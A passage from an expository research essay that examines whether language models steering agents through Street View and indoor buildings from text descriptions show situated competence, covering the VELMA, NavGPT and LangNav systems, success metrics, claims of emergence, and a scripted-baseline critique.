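# Navigation by language models given only text descriptions: evidence of situated competence and how to test for it

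## How a language model is made to navigate through text

A language model is a computer program that predicts how text will continue. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to steer agents through city streets, buildings and simulated rooms without giving the models any images. An agent here is little more than a position and a heading in a computer's record of a place. Software describes the agent's surroundings in a sentence or two, the model outputs a word such as "left", and the agent turns left. This sometimes works with the stronger models, even on routes of several hundred metres through Manhattan.

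Researchers disagree about what that success shows. Some call it an emergent skill, because the models had no training in acting in a visual environment. Others suspect that the sentences supplied to the model account for much of it. There is also a philosophical argument over whether a program that has only ever processed words could understand where it is going. All these disputes concern the same fairly simple machinery.

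### From the next word to the next move

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any such sequence it returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is": the model should assign "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To produce longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole string is the product of the single predictions, where the bar means "given":

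P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has urged people to distinguish language models from the products built around them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that a language model, in the strict sense, is just a function from token sequences to probabilities, and that ChatGPT is an application containing such a function. The function alone does not hold conversations. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) described how developers turn it into a chatbot by putting hidden text before the user's question, so that the whole reads like the script of a dialogue and the most likely continuation is an answer.

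Navigation systems use the same trick. Their designers write the prompt, meaning the text that the model has to continue, so that a sensible next word is a move. Schumann, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *VELMA*, a system for Google Street View, put the rule this way:

aₜ = the word w in A with the highest P(w | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the prompt at step t, and A is the set of five action words: forward, left, right, turn around, stop. Suppose the model gives "forward" a probability of 0.40, "left" 0.15 and "right" 0.05, and spreads most of the rest over words outside A, such as "the". The agent goes forward because "forward" is the most probable word in A. This rule yields a legal move no matter how little the model understands of the prompt, so legal moves alone are not evidence of competence.

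### One step and the next

The interface between the model and the place consists of the prompt, any memory, the list of allowed actions, and the verbaliser, the software that turns surroundings into sentences. The place is usually represented as a graph. In the street version, each node is a spot with a 360-degree panorama, edges join neighbouring spots, and the agent's state is the node it occupies and the angle it faces.

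The verbaliser turns the agent's current state into a sentence describing what is there, and the system appends that sentence to the prompt. The model outputs an action, and the environment carries it out, which changes the agent's node or heading. The cycle then repeats from the new state.

In an invented example, an agent receives the instruction "Go straight to the crossroads, take a left by the pharmacy, and stop once a fountain is on your right." The agent starts one node before the crossroads, facing it.

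| Step | Sentence added to the prompt | Model's word | What the environment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none, an ordinary stretch of street) | forward | moves the agent to the crossroads |
| 2 | There is a 4-way intersection. There is a pharmacy slightly to your left. | left | turns the agent on the spot |
| 3 | There is a 4-way intersection. There is a pharmacy slightly to your right. | forward | moves the agent into the side street |
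| 4 | (none) | forward | moves the agent one node on |
| 5 | There is a fountain on your right. | stop | ends the run |

By step 5, the prompt contains the task description, the instruction and the whole record above, in order. The model by itself retains nothing between calls, so this text is its only memory of the trip.

The pharmacy is on the agent's left at step 2 and on its right at step 3, although only the agent has turned. An egocentric description holds from the agent's own position and heading, so a turn can make it false. An allocentric description does not depend on the agent. If the agent set out facing north, the pharmacy is on the north-west corner of the crossroads at every step. In the table, the verbaliser works out the change from left to right, and the model only reads the result.

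Systems differ in how they produce the descriptions. In the Street View system, the verbaliser counts the edges at a node to announce an intersection, and an image-matching program checks the views for landmarks that the instruction mentions. *NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) is a similar indoor system that captions 24 views at every stop and has the model write out its reasoning before it picks the next viewpoint. *LangSuit·E* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses no images. It describes simulated rooms to the model only in sentences such as "You can see a red ball on your right", and it mentions only objects within range that no wall hides. This removes vision errors from the test, so a wrong move is harder to blame on a bad caption. The model also has to work out more for itself, for instance that four right turns of 90 degrees restore its original heading.

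A text-only model is one whose training data contained text but no images or video. A multimodal model has trained on images or video too, even if a given test shows it only text. GPT-4, which is used in both the Street View system and the related indoor system, is multimodal. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes its first stage of training as next-word prediction on "a large dataset of text and image data". When GPT-4 follows a route from descriptions, it therefore shows that a model can navigate without seeing the place, but not that a model could learn to do so from language alone.

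### Streets and buildings

The task predates the language models that now attempt it. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) named the task, in which an agent must follow a written route instruction through a real building it has not seen before and decide for itself when to stop. The paper's dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), uses panoramas of 90 buildings. Its paths average 10 metres and cross four to six edges of the building's graph.

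*Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) moved the task outdoors, to a graph of 29,641 Street View panoramas in New York. Writers followed each route through the panoramas and described it as they went. *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem* (Schumann and Riezler, 2020) collected instructions for the same streets from writers who saw only a route on a map with no street names. Other people then tried out each instruction in Street View. This collection, Map2seq, was meant for training programs that write directions. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) used it to test how well programs follow directions.

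| | Room-to-Room | Touchdown | Map2seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | indoors | Manhattan streets | the same streets |
| Instructions | 21,567 | 9,326 | 7,672 |
| Mean route, in nodes | 6.0 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| Mean instruction, in tokens | 29.0 | 89.6 | 55.1 |

Nodes are ten metres apart, so a Map2seq route covers roughly 400 metres. Map2seq is the easier of the two street tests because the agent starts facing the right way and the route is always the shortest one to the goal, which leaves fewer sensible options at each intersection. In Touchdown, the agent starts facing a random direction, so the instructions first tell it how to orient itself ("Turn around such that the scaffolding is on your right"), and a route can run almost in a circle.

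The chance of completing a route by luck depends on its length. In R2R, which is set indoors, Anderson and colleagues tested an agent that turns to a random heading and then makes five forward moves. It succeeded on 13.2% of the test routes, compared with 86.4% for people. In Touchdown, which is set on city streets, random moves completed only 0.2% of routes. A score of 15% would therefore be barely above chance in R2R but far above it in Touchdown, so raw percentages from the two settings are not directly comparable.

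The street instructions are heavily egocentric. In a sample of 25 from Map2seq, Schumann and Riezler found egocentric relations ("at the end of the park on your right") in every one. Allocentric relations, by which they and Chen and colleagues mean relations between objects, appeared in nine. Of 25 Touchdown navigation instructions, 23 contained egocentric relations and 17 contained allocentric ones. An agent on these routes mostly has to match phrases that are true from a particular spot and heading, so it matters a great deal whether the model or the verbaliser does the matching.

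### What counts as success

Researchers who study street navigation report task completion, and those who study indoor navigation report success rate. Both are the share of runs in which the agent stops at or near the goal. Touchdown counts a stop on the goal node or a neighbouring one, and R2R counts a stop within three metres. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends measuring such distances along a walkable path, since an agent on the wrong side of a wall can be near the goal in a straight line but far from it on foot.

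Three other measures fill in the picture. Key point accuracy is the share of correct decisions at the start, at the intersections along the reference route and at the goal. Oracle success asks whether the agent would have succeeded had it stopped at the point on its path nearest the goal. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, marks down detours. It is the mean over all runs of

S × l / max(p, l)

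where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p the length of the path taken.

Suppose an agent attempts four routes, each 400 metres long with three intersections and so five key points.

| Run | Path taken | S | Key points right | Oracle success | S × l / max(p, l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the route and stops at the goal | 400 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | yes | 1.0 |
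| B: takes a wrong turn, walks 200 m, comes back, stops at the goal | 800 m | 1 | 4 of 5 | yes | 0.5 |
| C: follows the route but stops 60 m past the goal | 460 m | 0 | 4 of 5 | yes | 0 |
| D: takes a wrong turn at the last intersection and stops elsewhere | 400 m | 0 | 3 of 5 | no | 0 |

The same four walks score 80% on key point accuracy, 75% on oracle success, 50% on task completion and 0.375 on SPL, so any score quoted for an agent should be given with the name of its metric.

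Run C counts as a success under oracle success but as a failure under plain success. A large gap between the two rates suggests trouble in learning when to stop, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). People also showed a small gap in R2R, where their oracle success rate was 90.2%, about four points above their plain success rate.

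Key point accuracy can make an agent seem much better at navigation than it is, because one wrong decision may make it fail a whole route. In tests by Schumann and colleagues on Map2seq, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 57.7% of key points right and completed 3.2% of the routes. That completion rate is roughly what one would expect from its accuracy. An agent with a 57.7% chance of being right at each of five independent key points would get all five right on about 6% of routes, and many routes have more than five.

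*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL ignores turning on the spot and cannot be used to compare datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length. SPL scores on R2R therefore cannot be compared with scores on the street routes. SPL also rewards taking the shortest path, even if the instruction asked for a different one. Researchers use separate measures for faithfulness to the instructed route, such as normalised dynamic time warping, which penalises departures from a reference path (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow*).

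### Reaching, tracking and understanding

Anderson and colleagues required the agent to stop by itself because they wanted it to understand that it had reached the goal, and "not merely stumble upon the goal". They treated a deliberate stop as a sign of this understanding, but it is a weak sign. One baseline in the Street View tests is a rule that walks forward until it has covered the average length of a route, and such a rule can occasionally stop at the right time without representing a goal.

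The measures above show whether the agent reaches the goal. They provide only indirect evidence of whether it gets there by tracking its situation and whether it understands what it is doing.

Tracking is part of situated competence, the ability to choose suitable actions from one's own position and heading, and to keep doing so when the surroundings, the wording or the goal change. A good score on a fixed set of routes does not establish this ability. An agent could complete the invented route with a crude rule: go forward by default, turn left the first time the word "pharmacy" appears, and stop at the word "fountain". Such a rule is a shortcut, a regularity that produces right answers without the ability under test. It would score 100% on this route but fail if there were a second pharmacy before the crossroads, or if the fountain came into view on the left. Failing a route does not establish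 that an agent lacks the ability either, because an agent that has tracked its position perfectly may still walk past the goal if the verbaliser leaves the fountain out of its description.

Even if an agent passed every test of tracking, whether it understands would remain an open question. Shanahan argued that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi lies. One could likewise argue that knowing "left" is a likely next word at a crossroads differs from knowing which way to turn. But Shanahan was describing the bare model. He thought it at least made sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, and a navigation system is more than a bare model because its words cause movement, which leads to new observations. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that a mechanism for predicting words could, at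 least in principle, also be a user of meaning. Working by next-word prediction therefore does not rule out understanding. How much else the agent would need depends on one's theory of grounding, that is, of what connects words or internal states to the things they are about.

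## The claim that navigation skill emerges from language training

The claim that navigation is an emergent skill dates from 2023 and comes from researchers who built some of the first text-driven agents. After steering GPT-4 through Manhattan, Schumann and colleagues noted that language models have no explicit training in acting in a visual environment, and concluded: "This is emergent behavior unearthed by verbalizing the VLN [vision-and-language navigation] task". The word "unearthed" suggests that the model already had the ability when its training ended, and that describing the task in words only made it usable. Zhou and colleagues interpreted their tests inside buildings similarly. A third system from the same year, LangNav, added evidence about what a model can learn from descriptions of places. All three ran on models that are now several generations old, so their scores show how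 the claim arose but don't indicate what current models can do.

### VELMA: two examples and a street

Schumann and colleagues' Street View system, VELMA, does a good deal of processing before the language model chooses anything. First, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, lists the landmarks mentioned in the route instruction. Its prompt contains five sample instructions with lists that the researchers compiled by hand. An instruction yields 2.7 landmarks on average, ranging from a named café to a pallet of green sandbags. GPT-3's lists agreed almost perfectly with those that Schumann and colleagues made themselves for 50 instructions from each dataset.

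At every node, the system then looks for these landmarks in five views, each 60 degrees wide: left, slightly left, ahead, slightly right and right. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and the caption is "picture of" followed by the landmark. Some landmarks score high almost everywhere, so the system compares each score with the usual one for the same landmark:

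z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from about 20,000 panoramas in a separate part of the city. If z is above 3.5, the system treats the landmark as visible. In an invented example, "yellow truck" has a mean score of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A view that scores 0.23 has a z of 4, so the system treats a yellow truck as visible. A score of 0.21 gives a z of 3, which is below the threshold.

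Schumann and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the scores of a few landmarks. At a z of 3.0, their example view for "yellow truck" shows a white truck, and the one for "Bank of America" shows an HSBC branch. At 4.0, both views show the correct landmark. They did no systematic tuning because tuning on many routes would have undermined the purpose of a test with almost no examples.

The verbaliser uses template sentences to report any intersection and the visible landmarks that the instruction mentions. The model reads nothing else about the street, except for a remark about the direction of traffic at the start of some Touchdown routes.

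Schumann and colleagues also had to fix the environment. In the original Touchdown software, the agent automatically turned towards the nearest outgoing street after each forward move, so in some places the correct way to turn right was to go forward four times. An agent trained on thousands of routes can learn this quirk, but a language model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "right" cannot. The researchers removed the automatic turn and added a "turn around" action.

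The researchers do not update the model's weights. They give it only a short description of the task and two worked examples drawn at random from the training set, each a complete text record of a correct route. Routes take about 40 steps, so the two examples contain about 80 moves, most of them presumably "forward".

In a sample run, the instruction first tells the agent to orient itself so that a blue bench is on its right. The first observation puts the bench on the left. The model then outputs "turn around", and the next observation puts the bench on the right. Neither the instruction nor the first observation mentions this action, so something in the model has to connect a bench on the wrong side with turning around.

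The table gives the results, as percentages, on the development sets, which are routes that researchers hold back to check a system while they build it. Schumann and colleagues did not test the GPT models on the final test routes because of the cost and the risk of leaking the data.

| Model | Touchdown: key points right | Touchdown: routes completed | Map2seq: key points right | Map2seq: routes completed |
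|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.3 | 2.1 | 57.7 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral | 47.2 | 6.5 | 56.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 49.1 | 6.8 | 58.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 56.1 | 10.0 | 70.1 | 23.1 |
| Trained vision-based agent | 64.0 | 22.6 | 74.4 | 29.9 |

The agent in the last row is an earlier one by Schumann and Riezler, which receives image features directly and was trained on the full set of several thousand routes. GPT-4 reached 44% of that agent's completion rate on Touchdown and 77% on Map2seq. GPT-4 completed only about 10% of Touchdown routes, but random moves complete about 0.2%, so its result is hard to attribute to luck.

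GPT-4 also turned back on some routes. After walking past the goal, it sometimes output "turn around" and returned a few steps. Schumann and colleagues report this without a count, so it is unclear how many routes succeeded because of it. It is still suggestive, because a similar habit appeared in a smaller model only after special training that GPT-4 did not have. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model (trained it further on a particular task) and let it act on its own mistaken moves during training. That model learned to overshoot an uncertain stopping point and walk back once a landmark confirmed that it had gone too far.

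The fine-tuned model completed 45.3% of the Map2seq development routes, about twice GPT-4's rate, using the same kind of text descriptions. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to complete many routes that GPT-4 failed, so their quality cannot explain all of its failures.

### NavGPT: captions and written reasoning

NavGPT, the indoor system, gives the model much more text. At each stop it captions 24 views, covering eight directions at three heights, and GPT-3.5 condenses the three captions for each direction into one sentence. An object detector adds a list of objects within three metres, with distances from the simulator's depth record. The prompt also gives the bearing and distance of every viewpoint the agent could walk to next, in the form "right 61.44, 1.40m".

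GPT-4 then writes a "thought" and names the next viewpoint. Its earlier thoughts and actions stay in the prompt, along with descriptions of past viewpoints, which GPT-3.5 shortens to one sentence each to keep the prompt from getting too long. The prompt contains no worked example of a route, but it does include instructions to check at each step whether the model has reached the destination and, if not, where it is on the route. Other instructions are to avoid places it has already visited and to move closer if the goal is in sight but more than three metres away.

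Zhou and colleagues tested this system on R2R routes in 11 buildings. GPT-4 succeeded on 34% of them, compared with 72% for DuET, the best of the trained systems they compared. A version of DuET that started from the weights of a general image-and-text model and had no navigation training succeeded on 1%.

The untrained DuET's 1% is a weak standard for judging GPT-4's 34%, since even Anderson and colleagues' random agent managed 13% on the R2R test routes. Trained agents from 2018 are a better comparison. The agent released with R2R reached 21% on these buildings, and a successor, Speaker-Follower, reached 35%. Without navigation training, GPT-4 roughly matched systems that were five years old and had trained on the task.

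Much of Zhou and colleagues' case rests on the model's written thoughts. In one run, the instruction is to leave a kitchen by the door to the right of a large black bookcase. No bookcase is in view, and the model writes this in its thoughts. The agent then moves around the kitchen until it finds a bookcase behind it on the left, and takes the door. In another run, the agent has to find a sink and heads for a bathroom because a sink is likely to be there. Zhou and colleagues describe such runs as evidence of planning, common sense and progress tracking.

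These transcripts were selected, though, and the thoughts can be false. Zhou and colleagues also print a failure in which GPT-4 wrote "I have turned right into the next room" while the agent was still outside the room. They attribute this to the one-sentence summaries, which left out details needed to compare one viewpoint with the next. That may well be the cause, but it also means that a thought about progress can fit the story so far whether or not the agent has made that progress. Using the thoughts as evidence of tracking would require checking them against the agent's actual position over many routes.

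### The drawing of the route

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 draw a route from above. They chose one run in which the agent had correctly gone from a sewing room past a glass cabinet and a bed to a bathroom sink. They gave GPT-4 the run's history and had it plot the visited viewpoints with Pyplot, a Python plotting library. The relative positions in the drawing were correct, and the researchers wrote of a "stunning awareness of spatial relations".

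What this shows depends on what the prompt supplied. The history included the turning angles and the distances between viewpoints. It even stated the new heading after each turn, as in "from right 26.01 to right 87.45", so the software had already added up the turns. To place the next point, one only has to apply

x_new = x + d × sin θ

y_new = y + d × cos θ

where θ is the heading, measured clockwise from a fixed direction, and d is the distance walked. The first move in this run was 1.40 metres at a heading of 87.45 degrees. Starting from (0, 0), the agent is then at about (1.40, 0.06). The next heading was 179.34 degrees. If that move had been 2 metres long, the agent would have ended up at about (1.42, −1.94), almost directly "below" the previous point.

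This is path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements and turns, with the measurements given as numbers. GPT-4 did have to pick the right numbers out of a wordy history and use them correctly, but a schoolchild with a protractor could produce the same drawing without any sense of the house. One successful route is also very little evidence. The drawing does not show that GPT-4 had a cognitive map, because such a map would also have to support routes it had never travelled, such as a short cut from the sink back to the sewing room.

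Zhou and colleagues also tried the reverse task. Given the actions and observations but not the thoughts, GPT-4 wrote a usable instruction for the same route. This is closer to ordinary summarising than to navigation, but it shows that the model could pick out the landmarks that mattered from a long, repetitive record.

### LangNav: lessons from invented houses

*LangNav* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent with only a few expert routes to learn from does better with sentences or with image features. An expert route here is a real R2R route with the correct move at every step. The system captions each direction the agent could walk ("To your 30 degree right is...") and fine-tunes the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to name the right one.

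The success rates below are for R2R buildings that the agents had not seen.

| Agent | 10 expert routes | 100 expert routes |
|---|---|---|
| RecBert, with image features | 9% | 19% |
| DuET, with image features | 12% | 23% |
| Llama 2, with descriptions | 11% | 19% |
| Llama 2, with descriptions and 10,000 routes written by GPT-4 | 32% | 34% |

The full LangNav system in the last row clearly beat both vision-based agents, but the advantage came from the extra routes. In the third row, the text agent was given only the same expert routes as the vision-based agents and did about as well as they did. That result counts against the conclusion, sometimes drawn from the full system's success, that text is a better medium than images when data is scarce. Text made the extra routes easier to produce, since a language model can write descriptions of a house much more easily than anyone can produce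 realistic pictures of one.

GPT-4 wrote the routes in two stages. It first received three real instructions and wrote ten more in the same style. For each new instruction, it then wrote a trip of five to seven steps through an imaginary home, including what lay in each direction and which way the agent went. In one trip, the agent enters a hallway, goes through a door with a potted plant beside it and stops at a bookshelf. The plant is still by the door when the agent gets there. The whole set cost about $500 and was based on ten real routes in a single building.

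Practice in fictional houses raised a small model's success rate in real buildings from 11% to 32%. I think the most natural interpretation, and a fair one, is that GPT-4's training left it with usable knowledge of how homes are laid out and how people move through them.

Another possible explanation is that the invented routes gave Llama 2 plenty of practice in matching the words of an instruction to the words of a caption, which may help without any knowledge of homes. Under either explanation, the quality of the model that wrote the routes mattered a lot. Llama 2 reached 31% success with 2,000 routes by GPT-4, but only 16% with 2,000 by GPT-3.5.

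Pan and colleagues found another advantage of text when they trained agents in ALFRED, a set of computer-rendered rooms, and tested them on R2R's photographs of real buildings. Without training on any R2R routes, the text agent succeeded on 18% of routes, compared with 7% for RecBert, which uses image features. A caption such as "a kitchen with a stove" reads the same whether the kitchen is rendered or real, but image features change with lighting and texture.

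The advantage disappears when data is plentiful. After training on all of R2R, LangNav reached 43%, against 55% for RecBert and 78% for the best vision-based system. Part of the gap between LangNav and the best system comes from the latter's training method, which used an oracle that supplied the correct next move whenever the system strayed. Without the oracle, that system reached 57%, still well ahead of LangNav.

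Captions were one source of LangNav's errors. Pan and colleagues corrected the captions by hand for ten routes on which the agent had gone wrong, and the agent then made the right choice on seven. The sample is small, and the people editing the captions knew the answer, but the result supports the view that bad descriptions can lead a competent agent to choose wrongly.

### From these results to "emergent"

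A defender of the claim could argue that GPT-4's navigation skill must have come from its general training and that the interface revealed it. On this view, GPT-4 had no training in choosing moves in a street or a building, and two worked examples are too few to teach the skill, since a vision-based agent trained on thousands of routes reached only 30% on Map2seq. NavGPT used no worked routes. Yet GPT-4 completed routes that an agent would almost never complete by chance, with both VELMA's terse sentences and NavGPT's long captions. The defender could add that stronger models did better and that GPT-4 sometimes corrected its own mistakes.

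How much of this is right depends partly on what "emergent" means. Schumann and colleagues use it for behaviour that nobody explicitly trained. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability more strictly, as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that one therefore cannot predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) traces this stricter usage to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" and to the idea that a change in quantity can cause a change in kind.

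A skill can be untrained, appear with scale, or be unpredicted. These are separate properties, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a program trained only on chess might improve abruptly once it reaches a certain size, and a skill that nobody trained might grow slowly and as forecast.

The 2023 results best support the claim that navigation skill "emerges" in the sense that it was not explicitly trained. Zhou and colleagues stress that NavGPT has no learnable parts and no prior experience of interactive navigation, and VELMA's two-example tests also left the models unchanged. LangNav does not qualify, since its model trained on navigation. But this claim is modest, because it covers both a skill that a model puts together from general knowledge and one that it picks up from the many written directions in its training text. GPT-4 had also trained on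 images, so for that model the claim does not establish that language was the source of the skill.

The worked examples in the prompts also complicate the claim. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports an argument by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). VELMA's examples do show the model the format and how moves follow observations. But they cannot fully explain the skill, because Llama 2 also received two examples and completed hardly any routes. In LangNav's interface, one worked route raised GPT-4's success only from 10% to 13%.

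In VELMA's tests, key point accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but size predicted accuracy poorly across model families. Meta's OPT barely matched the rule of always walking forward, even with 65 billion parameters, while Mistral, with seven billion, did as well as a Llama 2 model twice its size. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size at its release, so its lead over GPT-3 cannot be attributed to scale alone.

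Route completion does look like a sudden jump. Most models stayed at about 3% or below, and then GPT-4 reached 23% on Map2seq. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an objection to such jumps by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism. Let Z be a continuous score for a model of size s, and let τ be the threshold for success. A pass-or-fail test then reports

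A(s) = P(Z > τ)

and A can shoot up while Z improves gradually. Completing a route is a test of this kind, because the agent usually has to get every key point right.

By a rough calculation, an agent with GPT-3's 58.1% accuracy at key points would get all five right 6.6% of the time on a route with five independent key points, and one with GPT-4's 70.1% would do so 16.9% of the time. A 12-point gain in accuracy would thus multiply the completion rate by about 2.6. The actual completion rates on Map2seq, 9.2% for GPT-3 and 23.1% for GPT-4, differ by a factor of 2.5. Much of GPT-4's higher completion rate is therefore what one would expect from a moderate improvement in single decisions.

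The metric does not explain everything, though. Mixtral got slightly fewer key points right than Llama 2 on both datasets, yet it completed about three times as many routes on Touchdown and two and a half times as many on Map2seq. The difference must come from how the errors are distributed across routes. Suppose two agents each attempt ten routes of five key points each and get 30 of the 50 right. An agent that always stops in the wrong place completes no routes, while one that gets two routes entirely right and spreads its errors over the other eight completes two. Llama 2 may have had a persistent weakness of this sort, perhaps in stopping, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

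Evidence from outside navigation also suggests that some jumps in ability remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on two multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy and by two continuous measures. All three scores began to improve markedly once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting its training text, fell below a certain level. On this account, ability depends on how well a model predicts text, and size helps only by improving that prediction. This would fit the results for the large OPT, which did poorly, and the small Mistral, which did well, but it is a guess for now because Schumann and colleagues did not plot navigation against loss.

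*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but climbs steadily on a finer one. For someone who needs to get to the pharmacy, completing the route is what matters, so a rise in the completion rate from 3% to 23% is a real improvement, though it does not require a sudden change inside the model.

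The evidence is thinnest for the claim that navigation skill was not predicted. Showing this would require someone to extrapolate from smaller models and get it wrong, which none of the three groups did. Schumann and colleagues called the result remarkable, and Pan and colleagues wrote that it had been unclear whether text-only models could be fine-tuned for such a task. Both remarks show that researchers had no firm expectation, not that they had one that failed.

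The remaining step, from "untrained" to "already in the model", assumes that the interface does little more than translate. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists a change of prompt among the checks that a claim of emergence should survive, and the 2023 results allow a direct comparison. Without worked routes, GPT-4 succeeded on 34% of R2R routes in NavGPT's interface and on 10% in LangNav's. Both tests used unseen R2R buildings, so most of the 24-point difference presumably comes from the interface. Pan and colleagues suggest that NavGPT gained from its true distances and its written reasoning. The distances may have mattered less, since adding them to the object list raised success by only 0.7 points when Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5.

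## The rival view that the agents follow cues in the interface

GPT-4's uneven results indoors suggest that the interface handles some of the navigation, and the rival view is that it handles most of it. On this view, the software finds the landmarks, works out which side of the agent they are on, and reports every place where the agent can turn. The model only has to find the matching phrase in the instructions and output the word that goes with it. A model could do this reading task well without tracking where the agent is or which way it faces.

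### What the software settles before the model chooses

VELMA, the Street View system, shows how much help an interface can give. Its verbaliser reports only landmarks that the instruction names, so the observations repeat the instruction's wording almost exactly. If the instruction mentions a gray door on a brown building, the observation will too, so the model never has to work out that a "metal entrance" in one text is the "gray door" in the other.

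This filtering spares the model much of the searching a pedestrian would have to do, such as picking the right door out of hundreds. Schumann and colleagues report that a typical route involves about 200 views and that each landmark is usually visible in only one or two of them. Almost every sentence that mentions a landmark therefore marks a spot that matters for the instruction.

The verbaliser takes the intersections directly from the map, so the model never has to recognise one. At an ordinary crossroads, the environment also treats "right" as the right-most street ahead, so the model does not have to work with angles.

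*LM-Nav* (2022), a robot navigation system, also used GPT-3 to list the landmarks in an instruction. Other software scored those landmarks against images from every point on a map and planned the whole route in advance, so the language model did not choose any moves. VELMA's model has a harder task because it receives only what the agent can observe from its current position and has to decide when to carry out each part of the instruction.

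Indoor interfaces help in a different way, by listing the points the agent can walk to. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a list helps multimodal models that navigate from camera images. They used a continuous version of Room-to-Room, in which agents move in small steps instead of jumping between the nodes of a graph. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 5% of 100 routes when it chose its own steps and turns, and on 43% when it picked from ready-made waypoints. GPT-5.5 rose from 46% to 67%. The list made almost no difference for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 82.3% to 83.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 83% to 81%.

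A helpful interface can thus account for most of a weak model's score and almost none of a strong one's. GPT-4 is much older than GPT-5.5, so it was probably one of the models that gain a lot from such help. But this inference applies results from tests with images to tests with text.

### A route that a script could walk

If the model only matches phrases, a short script should be able to do the same job. Schumann and colleagues print one complete successful run, shortened to 14 moves, that can be used to test this idea. The agent's instructions are to face so that a blue bench is on its right, turn right at the end of the block, follow a park on the left, turn right at the next intersection, pass a black fire hydrant, and stop at a gray door on a brown building.

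Consider a script that tries four rules in order:

1. If the instruction starts by placing a landmark on one side and the observation puts it on the other, turn around.
2. At an intersection, make the next turn on a list of turns copied from the instruction.
3. If the observation mentions the last landmark in the instruction, stop.
4. Otherwise, go forward.

| Moves | What the verbaliser reports | Rule | Script's output |
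|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue bench on the left | 1 | turn around |
| 2–4 | blue bench on the right, then nothing | 4 | forward, three times |
| 5 | 3-way intersection | 2 | right |
| 6–9 | nothing, then the park on the left three times | 4 | forward, four times |
| 10 | 4-way intersection | 2 | right |
| 11–13 | nothing, then the hydrant twice | 4 | forward, three times |
| 14 | gray door on the left | 3 | stop |

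The script gets all 14 moves right without using the park or the hydrant. It stores only the number of turns it has made.

The script would fail on other instructions in the paper's appendix. In one, the walker must go through the first intersection and turn right at the next light, but the script would turn one intersection too early. Another puts the goal at a square just before a bike rental, so the last landmark is not the stopping place. A third includes a warning not to take a possible right turn, and a fourth has no usable landmark and ends a third of the way down a block. A programmer could fix the first problem with a rule for counting intersections, and some of the others with more patterns. But people phrase directions in so many ways that the patches would gradually become a general program for understanding directions, which is roughly what the language model provides.

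Schumann and colleagues report no test of such a script in the paper or its appendix, so its completion rate is unknown. This is a serious gap because scripts can do surprisingly well. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as the software for transit information kiosks, includes a script that calls the same tools in a fixed order. The script scored 77.1 overall and 93.5 on routing cases, while Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 56.7 overall. The script's score fell to 52.1 on cases that involve timing, and the models' advantage over it was concentrated in cases that need more than passing on a tool's output.

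If a script matched GPT-4's 23% on Map2seq, that would show that an agent can complete this share of the routes without situated competence, but not that GPT-4 works like the script. Whoever writes rule 1 already knows that a bench on the wrong side means the agent should turn around. GPT-4 had no such rule, although one of its two worked examples may have contained a similar move.

### Routes without landmarks

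Schumann and colleagues tested how much the landmark sentences matter by fine-tuning one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that contained these sentences and another on prompts that did not. The table gives the share of development routes completed, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Agent | Touchdown | Map2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, with landmark sentences | 23.4% | 41.3% |
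| Fine-tuned Llama, without them | 15.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4 with two examples and landmark sentences | 10.0% | 23.1% |

Removing the landmarks reduced the number of routes the agent completed by over a third on Touchdown but by less than a tenth on Map2seq. On Map2seq, a small model given no landmarks did much better than GPT-4 given all of them.

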